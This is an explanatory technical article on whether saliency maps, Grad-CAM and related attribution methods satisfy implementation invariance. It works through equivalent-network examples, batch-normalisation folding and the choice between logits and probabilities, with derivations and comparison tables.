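# Testing whether saliency maps and Grad-CAM stay the same when a model's weights change slightly

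## Saliency maps, Grad-CAM and the requirement of implementation invariance

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM are attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. Both are used with image classifiers, programs that sort images into classes such as "cat" or "pneumonia". They display the scores as an overlay on the image, with brighter areas marking larger contributions. People use them to check whether a model gets its answers for sensible reasons.

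But developers retrain models on new data, adapt them to new hospitals or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly recognises COVID-19 pneumonia on a chest X-ray, with a Grad-CAM map that highlights the hazy patches in both lungs. Its developers then fine-tune it, training it further on the specific task. Performance stays the same and the prediction is still correct, but the map now highlights other regions. The model may now use different evidence, or it may compute much the same thing as before, and the map has changed because the attribution method is sensitive to how the model's internals are arranged.

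One pair of pictures isn't enough to answer this question. Part of the answer comes from implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same explanation. How much of the X-ray case this requirement covers depends on what saliency maps and Grad-CAM calculate and on what "the same function" means.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this literature, has 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network passes them through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small window, say 3 by 3, slides across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers inside the window by a set of weights, sums the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the total into a new grid. Usually a ReLU, the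 function max(*z*, 0), then replaces negative totals with zero.

The resulting grid of activations is a feature map. A layer has many channels, each with its own weights and its own feature map. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write the total for channel $j$ at position $p$, before bias and ReLU, as

$$(K\star h)_j(p)=\sum_{u}\sum_{k}K_{jk}(u)\,h_k(p+u),$$

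where $h_k$ is the $k$-th incoming feature map, $u$ runs over the positions in the window and $K_{jk}(u)$ is a weight. Training sets the weights.

Later layers repeat this on the feature maps of earlier ones, typically on coarser and coarser grids. The last layers combine everything into one score per class, the logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

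$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{d}e^{S_d}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is approximately linear near any given image, and the weights of that linear approximation are the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels. For each input number, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit rises or falls as that number increases slightly. Backpropagation, which training also uses to compute gradients, computes all of these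 rates in a single backward pass.

Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{k\in\{R,G,B\}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|.$$

Take an image of 2 by 2 pixels, and suppose the slopes of the "cat" logit for red, green and blue are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 |
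| **Bottom** | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The saliency map is then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1\\0.3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left pixel is the brightest even though its steepest slope is negative, meaning that more green there would lower the cat score. The map shows how strongly the score responds to a change in each pixel, whether the score rises or falls.

Conventions vary between papers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, add up the three absolute slopes instead of taking the largest, which would make the two left-hand pixels in the example tie at 0.8. They also differentiate the softmax probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the logit. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for a companion technique that generates an image to maximize a class score. A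 comparison of two models has to use the same convention for both, or the maps will differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, whereas a saliency map works on pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose late layers because the channels there respond to larger structures, such as object parts, and the feature maps still preserve their locations.

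The method first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps $A^k$. It then computes the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every entry of every feature map, and averages each channel's gradient over all $Z$ positions. The average is the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero:

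$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only regions that contribute positively to the class score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

Suppose the layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, with these feature maps and gradients:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6\\1.0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&-0.2\\-0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

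The gradients average to 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2. So

$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\0.5&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Channel 1's gradient was largest at the bottom left, but the heatmap peaks at the top left, where channel 1 is most active. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, so the heatmap's spatial information comes only from the feature maps.

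The remaining steps mostly affect how the map looks. *X-Beat* (2026), a system that classifies images of heart traces, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, stretches it to the size of the image and lays it on top. Rescaling turns the example into 1, 0, 0.25 and 0. The last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used network, has 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

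Such maps can expose faults in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but less well on a separate test, where it scored 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures turned out to show mostly male doctors and almost only female nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, the retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test. Anyone who acts on a map like this trusts that it reflects what the network computes. That trust is misplaced if the map would highlight something else when different weights implement the same computation.

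### The requirement

This worry motivates the axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) named implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if their implementations differ. An attribution method satisfies the axiom if it always gives identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks.

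In a 2016 paper, Sundararajan and the same two colleagues had written that attribution should "ideally" depend only on a network's functionality, and presented this as a virtue of their own method. A year later they made it one of two axioms that every attribution method must satisfy. They turned to axioms because, when an attribution looked wrong in their experiments, they repeatedly found it hard to tell whether the model or the method was at fault.

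Their 2017 paper includes a pair of tiny equivalent networks with two inputs:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ are equal. If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output zero. So $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. But at $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, where both output 1, the first inner unit has the value 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$. A method that uses inner values may therefore give different results for the two networks.

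Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for requiring implementation invariance. First, attributing an output means assigning credit or blame for it to the input features, a definition that does not involve how the network is built. Second, a network with more freedom than it needs can represent the same function with several sets of weights. Training may arrive at any of them, depending on the random starting point, and it would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on which.

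It is easy to change a network's weights without changing its output. Doubling the weights and bias leading into one ReLU channel and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the output unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. So does swapping two channels along with their weights, and a hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Deng and colleagues proved that, for the common architectures they study, rescaling and reordering are the only well-behaved (technically, quasianalytic) operations that preserve the function for all settings of the weights. Particular settings can allow other changes that preserve the function, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms by which this happens.

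The other axiom in the 2017 paper, sensitivity, led to a third method that comes up often in this subject. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from a neutral baseline (for images, usually a black picture) in just one feature, and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero. Large networks flatten out too. In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues computed gradients for a photograph that a network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in the resulting map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the network's score rose slightly, to 0.9966.

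Integrated gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), the output of the network $f$ above stays at zero for the first half and then rises. The gradient is (1, −1) on the second half only, which gives scores of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. They add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. The scores for $g$ are the same.

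Input gradients and integrated gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the function the network computes. Grad-CAM does not satisfy it because it uses feature maps from inside the network. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) reports the same limitation for attributions computed in a learned internal space.

The axiom compares two models "under one shared explanation setup", as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) puts it, so the tester has to use the same baseline, colour convention and choice of output for both. The choice of output matters because Sundararajan and colleagues define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1, which for a classifier means a probability, whereas the saliency map of 2013 differentiates a logit. Suppose a second network adds the brightness of the top left pixel to every logit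 of the original. Softmax cancels the addition, so both networks give the same probabilities on every possible image, but the slope of each logit at that pixel shifts by 1. This doesn't violate the axiom, because the networks are equivalent in their probabilities but not in their logits. A tester who hasn't said which of these is "the function" could easily report a violation that isn't there.

### Same function, similar weights, same accuracy

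When people say that two models are "basically the same", they may mean that the models compute the same function, that their weights are nearly equal, or that they score equally well on a test. Two models can easily be the same in one of these senses but not another.

| Pair of models | Same function? | Weights close? | Same accuracy? | Does the axiom apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network and a copy with two channels swapped | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
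| A network and a copy with every weight nudged slightly | Almost never | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Two training runs from different random starts | Almost never | No | Roughly | No |

Implementation invariance applies only to pairs of models that compute the same function, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still states it that way, requiring equal outputs for all inputs $x$. Identical outputs on every test image wouldn't establish that two models are equivalent, because the gradient at an image depends on the outputs for slightly altered copies of it, which aren't in the test set.

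Whether two networks have similar weights is separate from whether they compute the same function. For example, multiplying the weights into a ReLU channel by a thousand and dividing the weights out of it by a thousand changes the weights greatly but leaves the function the same. A tiny change to the weights usually changes the function a little, and it may change the gradients more than the outputs.

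Equal accuracy is the weakest of the three. Two models that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on 20% of images if they never get the same image wrong. Retraining a model also ordinarily gives nearly the same accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In a pool where the starting weights, the order of the data and the other random choices all varied, mean accuracy was 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Apicella and colleagues stress that such models can still predict different classes for the same image, or predict the same class on different evidence. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often have conflicting attributions.

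This somewhat weakens the second reason for the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine training that could end at different sets of weights while "the underlying network function would remain the same". Real training runs almost always end at functions that are similar at best, so when two retrained models get different maps, the axiom has not been violated, and the maps may well reflect a real difference between the models.

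The same applies to the X-ray classifier. Fine-tuning changed its weights and almost certainly its function, so implementation invariance doesn't determine whether the heatmap should have stayed the same. Expecting similar functions to produce similar maps requires a kind of continuity, which Sundararajan and colleagues did not include among their axioms.

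## Which methods give identical maps for identical functions

The axiom applies to exact rewrites, which change a network's weights or layers but not its function. It doesn't apply to fine-tuning the X-ray classifier, which changes the function. For exact rewrites, we can work out by hand how a method behaves. A method fails if it gives different maps for even one pair of equivalent networks, so showing that it passes requires a proof that its scores depend only on the function.

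### Why gradients pass

For input gradients the proof is short. The slope of an output $F$ with respect to input number $i$ is by definition

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)=\lim_{t\to 0}\frac{F(x+t\,e_i)-F(x)}{t},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Only outputs appear on the right. Two networks with equal outputs therefore have equal slopes, and equal saliency maps. They don't even have to agree on every image, as long as they agree in some small region around $x$.

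Software doesn't compute this limit, though. Backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer, using weights and activations that do differ between the two networks. The chain rule guarantees that the product comes out the same. Take the two small networks from the 2017 paper,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

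at the input (3, 1). In both, every ReLU receives a positive number and so has slope 1. Multiplying along each route gives 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, whichever network one starts from.

Integrated gradients also give identical maps for identical functions. The straight line from the baseline to the input doesn't depend on the model, and both networks have the same gradient at each point on it, so the averages are equal. For $f$, with baseline (0, 0), the scores were (1.5, −0.5). For $g$, the input at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $(3\alpha,\alpha)$. The inner unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ stays at zero until $\alpha=1/3$. After that the outer unit receives $(3\alpha-1)-\alpha=2\alpha-1$, which turns positive at $\alpha=1/2$. So the gradient of $g$ is zero on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second half, and the scores are again (1.5, −0.5).

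Occlusion, which covers a region and records how much the output changes, passes because it uses only the model's outputs. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, also passes, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). The 2017 paper argued that only integrated gradients satisfies this axiom together with a few others, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point to later counterexamples and replace the argument with new sets of axioms.

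All of these proofs assume the shared settings that the axiom requires. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives an example in which changing the baseline changes the result. For the function $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients give (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0). The number of steps also matters, because software replaces the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 gradients according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Methods that sample need the same random draws for both networks, and *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) states this condition for its own attribution method.

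That paper adds a second condition, that both networks are differentiable at the relevant points. A ReLU has no slope at zero, where its graph bends. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two coordinates are equal all along the line between these points, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it and integrated gradients are undefined. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the maximum is written. If the slope of a ReLU at zero is set to zero, as is common, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ gets the scores (0, 1) and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ gets (1, 0). Exact ties are rare in most of a photograph, but a uniform area, such as the black border of an X-ray, can produce many of them in layers that take a maximum over neighbouring positions.

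Preprocessing causes trouble more often. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two matched networks for handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same images coded from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical. Their integrated gradients maps differ when the baseline is all zeros, because zero encodes black for the first network and white for the second. The difference disappears when both use a black image as the baseline.

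Preprocessing that multiplies the pixels can also change plain gradients. If one network takes raw pixels and an equivalent network takes pixels that a separate program has already divided by 0.2, the second network's gradients are 0.2 times as large. If all three colours have the same divisor, rescaling the map removes the factor. If the divisors differ, the largest of the three gradients at a pixel may belong to a different colour, and the map can change shape. Taking both gradients with respect to the same raw pixels avoids the problem.

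### Why DeepLIFT fails

DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each unit's activation at the input with its activation at a baseline. Its original version, the Rescale rule, amounts to backpropagation with one change, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved. At each nonlinearity, the method replaces the slope at the input with the average slope between baseline and input:

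$$\frac{\text{output at the input}-\text{output at the baseline}}{\text{received at the input}-\text{received at the baseline}}.$$

The final score is the product of these slopes, the weights along the path, and the difference between input and baseline. Such a large step can cross flat regions where ordinary gradients vanish, but it makes the scores depend on how the network computes its function, as in the two small networks at input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

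| | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outer unit receives, at the baseline | −1 | 0 |
| Outer unit receives, at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Average slope of the outer unit | (1 − 0) / (1 + 1) = ½ | (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1 |
| Average slope of the inner unit for $x_1$ | (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1 | (2 − 0) / (2 + 1) = ⅔ |
| Average slope of the inner unit for $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
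| Score of $x_2$ | 1 × 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5 | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. Network $f$ subtracts it in the outer unit, so that unit's input rises from −1, its average slope is lower, and both scores are closer to zero than in $g$.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for average slopes. That is right for networks in general, but the formula they print for it is an equality, because the intermediate differences cancel in a single chain of functions. The problem arises when several inputs meet in one unit. DeepLIFT's scores on these networks must add up to the change in output, which is 1 here. That would determine the score of a single input, but two inputs can have different scores with the same sum, such as (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1).

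*Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant. That can't be right in general, because the example above uses only additions, ReLUs and the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, but implementation invariance requires identical scores.

### Why the verdict on LRP depends on the rule

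Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. Under the common ε-rule, each gets a part proportional to what it contributed. (The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the calculations below ignore it.)

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP gives different scores for $f$ and $g$. But Ancona and colleagues proved that on networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input, which can't differ between equivalent networks. Working through the example by hand suggests that both can be true, depending on whether the bias, here −1, counts towards the total when a unit divides its share.

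Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the total. In $f$, the outer unit then has contributions of 3 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias, which add up to its output of 1. The inputs therefore get 3 and −1, and the bias gets the remaining −1. In $g$, the outer unit assigns 2 to the inner unit for $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The inner unit's total is 3 − 1 = 2, so $x_1$ gets 3/2 of the 2 assigned to that unit, which is 3. Both networks therefore give the map (3, −1).

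The version of the rule in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has no bias term. With this version, the contributions of 3 and −1 in $f$ total 2, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In $g$, the contributions of 2 and −1 total 1, and the inner unit's whole share goes to $x_1$, so the scores are (2, −1). A tester who reports that "LRP" passed or failed has to say which rule the software applied.

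You and colleagues also show a failure unrelated to biases. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, multiply activations by one another, and a recent LRP variant called AttnLRP splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the product is computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, $x_3$ gets 12 and the other two inputs split the remaining 12, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it is computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. You and colleagues then built two small image classifiers that differed only in this grouping, and their LRP scores were not fully correlated. Batch normalisation layers can also break LRP's invariance, according to earlier work they cite, and one way to avoid this is to put the network into a standard form before applying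 LRP.

### The rewrites that Grad-CAM survives

Grad-CAM uses feature maps from inside the network, so it isn't guaranteed to give identical maps for two networks that compute the same function. Reordering or rescaling channels, the two most familiar ways to change the weights without changing the function, does leave its maps unchanged.

Grad-CAM produces the same map if two channels swap places and the next layer's weights swap to match. Each feature map keeps its gradient and therefore its weight $\alpha_k^c$, so Grad-CAM adds up the same terms in a different order.

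For rescaling, suppose the network multiplies channel $k$ by a positive factor $s$ and the next layer divides its incoming weights by $s$. The new feature map is $sA^k$. A change of one unit in it now has only $1/s$ of the old effect on the logit, so every gradient shrinks by that factor, and so does their average:

$$\frac{\alpha_k^c}{s}\cdot sA^k=\alpha_k^cA^k.$$

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, doubling the first channel changes its top left activation from 4 to 8 and its weight from 0.5 to 0.25, so their product stays 2. The factor has to be positive because multiplying by a negative number before a ReLU doesn't give the same result as multiplying after it.

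These two results apply broadly because, by Deng and colleagues' theorem, no other well-behaved rewrite preserves the network's function for every setting of the weights in the architectures they study. Grad-CAM gives identical maps in both cases if it is computed at the same point in the two networks.

The argument extends to any invertible linear mixing of channels. Write $a_p$ for the list of all channel activations at position $p$, and let a rewrite replace it with $Ma_p$ for some invertible matrix $M$, which the next layer undoes. By the chain rule, the gradient at each position gets multiplied by the transpose of $M^{-1}$, and averaging over positions doesn't affect that matrix. If $\alpha$ is the list of channel weights, then

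$$\big((M^{-1})^{\top}\alpha\big)^{\top}(Ma_p)=\alpha^{\top}M^{-1}Ma_p=\alpha^{\top}a_p.$$

Srinivas warns in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that an invertible transform can make a network's features unintelligible without changing what the model does. Grad-CAM still gives the same map as long as the transform is linear and does not mix positions. The map can change if the transform adds a constant to the feature maps or moves their contents to other positions.

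### Adding a constant to every logit

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) used the argument about constants to criticize CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*. CAM applies to networks that end with one map per class, where each class's logit is the average of its map. CAM displays that map after setting negative values to zero and dividing by the maximum.

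Suppose the map for "cat" has the values (3, 1, −1, 1), which average to a logit of 1. Adding 2 to every value in every class map raises all logits by 2. Softmax cancels this shift, so the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the displayed map changes.

| | Original | With 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| Class map | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 5, 3, 1, 3 |
| Logit | 1 | 3 |
| Negatives to zero, then divide by the maximum | 1, 0.33, 0, 0.33 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 |
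| Min-max scaling of the untouched map | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Negatives to zero, then min-max scaling | 1, 0.33, 0, 0.33 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Kim and colleagues note that min-max scaling, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, removes this failure. The order of operations matters, though, as the last row shows. Grad-CAM applies its ReLU before this scaling, so the constant affects which values the ReLU sets to zero.

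Grad-CAM on the class maps gives the same picture as CAM. A class's logit is the average of the $Z$ values in its map, so the gradient is $1/Z$ everywhere on that map and zero on the maps of other classes. The same change would not affect Grad-CAM computed one layer earlier, because a bias added later changes neither the feature maps there nor the gradients.

CAM can give different maps even when two networks have the same logits, unlike the two in the example above. In a modified example, one network adds 2 to every value and then averages, while the other averages first and then adds 2. Both have a logit of 3, and their logits are equal for every class and every image, but the first has the class map (5, 3, 1, 3) and the second has (3, 1, −1, 1).

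### Folding batch normalisation into a convolution

A routine deployment step can also introduce a constant. The following derivation from the Grad-CAM formula does not come from a paper.

Many networks have a batch normalisation layer after each convolution. During training, this layer standardises each channel using statistics of the current batch of images. After training, the statistics are fixed, so the layer just multiplies each channel by a number $s$ and adds a number $t$. Deployment software often folds this step into the convolution by multiplying that channel's weights and bias by $s$ and then adding $t$ to the bias. This removes a layer without changing the function, apart from rounding.

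Now let Grad-CAM read the output of the convolution in both versions. Call the original output $z_k$, and let $\bar g_k$ be the average gradient of the logit with respect to $s_kz_k+t_k$, the value after normalisation. Before folding, the feature map is $z_k$ and its weight is $s_k\bar g_k$. After folding, the feature map is $s_kz_k+t_k$ and its weight is $\bar g_k$. Before the final ReLU, the two maps are

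$$\sum_k s_k\bar g_k z_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_k s_k\bar g_k z_k+\sum_k\bar g_kt_k.$$

The extra sum is the same at every position, so folding shifts the whole map up or down by a constant.

For example, suppose a single channel has values of 1 and 3 at its two positions, a scale of 1, a shift of −2 and an average gradient of 1. Before folding, Grad-CAM's map is (1, 3), which becomes (0.33, 1) when divided by its maximum. After folding, the convolution's output is (−1, 1) and the ReLU removes the negative value, so the map is (0, 1) and the first position drops from a third of the maximum brightness to zero. With a shift of −4, both values would be negative after folding and the map would be blank.

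A tester can avoid this by reading both networks after the normalisation, or after the ReLU that usually follows it, where the two versions have the same values. Code that looks up "the last convolutional layer" by name can go wrong, because the name refers to different quantities in the two networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the implementation invariance of Grad-CAM and its relatives as layer-dependent, and this mismatch is an example.

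HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient (Cai, 2025, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*). Folding then adds $\sum_k t_k g_k(p)$ at position $p$, where $g_k(p)$ is the gradient there. This sum can vary across the image, so folding can change the map's shape as well as its level.

### Moving the feature maps sideways

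Grad-CAM assumes that each cell of the feature map represents the matching part of the image. Another short derivation shows that the network's function doesn't guarantee this.

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions, and compute the logits from those averages. Suppose we add a step before the pooling that shifts every feature map one cell to the right, with the last column wrapping round to become the first. A row of activations (0, 4, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 4, 1). The shift leaves every average unchanged (1.25 for this row), so the logits are the same for every image.

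Moving the cells doesn't change the gradients either, because each logit depends on a channel only through its average, which makes the gradient equal at every position in the channel. Grad-CAM therefore applies the same channel weights to the moved maps, and the whole heatmap shifts by one cell, or 32 pixels for a 7 by 7 grid over a 224 by 224 pixel image. HiResCAM's heatmap shifts too, because the two methods give the same map when applied to the layer just before the averaging, as Cai explains.

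A much more drastic inserted step could put each channel's total in the top left cell and set the rest to zero, which also preserves the average. Any heatmap that isn't blank would then highlight the top left corner, whatever the image shows.

Such a layer is unlikely to appear in ordinary software, so it is a much smaller practical problem than folding. But it rules out rescaling the finished heatmap as a repair, because rescaling cannot recover where the heatmap's contents were before the move. Choosing between logits and probabilities makes no difference either, because the two networks produce the same values for each.

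### Logits or probabilities

For gradients, that choice does matter. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that adding any function of the image, $q(x)$, to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of $q$. The earlier example, which added one pixel's brightness to every logit, is a special case.

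Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the logits are $2x_1$ for "cat" and $x_2$ for "dog". The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0), so the saliency map shows only the first pixel. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 5), which makes the second pixel brighter than the first, even though the model assigns every image the same probabilities as before.

The gradient of the probability doesn't have this problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it from the softmax formula, and one can rearrange their result as

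$$\nabla P_c=P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_{d\neq c}\frac{P_d}{1-P_c}\nabla S_d\Big).$$

The large brackets contain the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the other classes' logits. The weights add up to one, so a term added to every logit cancels. At $x_1=x_2=0$ in the example, both probabilities are 0.5, and the gradient of the cat probability is 0.25 × (2, −1) = (0.5, −0.25) before and after the addition.

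Training does not constrain the common term either, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore end with the same probabilities near an image but very different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logit gradients "meaningless on their own". To explain why the maps still look sensible, they suggest that the logits also carry information about what typical images of a class look like. In experiments with small photographs, training that strengthened this information made the gradient maps more structured, and training that weakened it made them less structured. If they are right, a logit map reflects both what makes an image typical of its class and how the network tells the classes apart.

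Probabilities also have a drawback, because the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is tiny when the network is nearly certain. It is about 0.006 for the "reflex camera" photograph, which has a score of 0.9938. Lerma and Lucas therefore think that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. Selvaraju and colleagues defined it with logits, although some published code uses probabilities.

In a single map, the factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map removes it, unless the factor is so small that the gradient has already been rounded to zero. This explains why Grad-CAM gave Lerma and Lucas nearly the same picture for the logarithm of the probability as for the probability itself, since the two gradients differ only by the factor $P_c$. Lerma and Lucas did see a difference with a method that adds up gradients from many versions of an image, because $P_c$ varies from one version to the next.

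A tester can avoid both problems by subtracting the average of all logits from the logit of interest and differentiating the result. Any term common to all the logits cancels, and the gradient doesn't fade as the network becomes certain. The difference equals $\log P_c$ minus the average log-probability over all classes, so it depends only on the probabilities, and two networks with equal probabilities must have the same gradients.

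Computing Grad-CAM from probabilities instead of logits removes only some of the differences between maps for identical functions. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas modified an image classifier without changing its probabilities, and its Grad-CAM maps changed when they used logits but not when they used probabilities. Using probabilities also cancels the constant that Kim and colleagues add to every class map, because the channel weights then add up to zero. The shift from folding batch normalisation generally remains, since each channel has its own $t_k$, and so does the sideways move.

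Two networks give equal probabilities on every image exactly when, for each image, their logits differ by the same amount for every class. Each method is therefore assessed separately for networks with equal logits and for networks with equal probabilities but different logits. The verdicts below assume that the method uses the same settings for both networks and that both are differentiable at the input.

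| Method | Equal logits | Only equal probabilities | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map of a logit | Identical | Can differ | A common term changes the gradient |
| Saliency map of a probability | Identical | Identical | Same raw pixels for both |
| Integrated gradients of a probability | Identical | Identical | Same baseline and number of steps |
| SmoothGrad of a probability | Identical | Identical | Same random draws |
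| Occlusion of a probability | Identical | Identical | Same patch and filling |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Can differ | Can differ | Networks $f$ and $g$ |
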